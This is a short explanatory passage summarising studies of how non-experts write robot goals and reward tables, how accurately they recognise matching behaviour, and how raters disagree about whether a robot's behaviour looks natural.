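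In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) asked people without AI expertise to watch a simple robot task and write down either its goal, as a list of facts to make true, or a table of rewards. In the main study, 18% of the goals and 47% of the rewards were correct. Many participants listed facts that were true only partway through the task, such as the robot holding a suitcase that it later put down. When a revised video showed which facts had stopped being true, 73% of the goals and 67% of the rewards were correct. Goals took about half as long to write, and most people preferred them, but they were not clearly more accurate.

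Recognising the right behaviour may be easier than specifying it. Another group in the same study saw a written goal or reward and chose the matching video from three. They were right 93% of the time for goals and 91% for rewards. These figures are not directly comparable with those for writing, because guessing would be right a third of the time.

This advantage seems smaller for how a robot does a task than for whether it finishes. The two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* agreed much less about whether behaviour looked natural, with a correlation of 0.54, than about whether the task was complete. Two people may agree that a drawer is open but disagree about whether the robot opened it properly. A designer who wants the label to cover both has to decide what "properly" means, or whose judgement to use.
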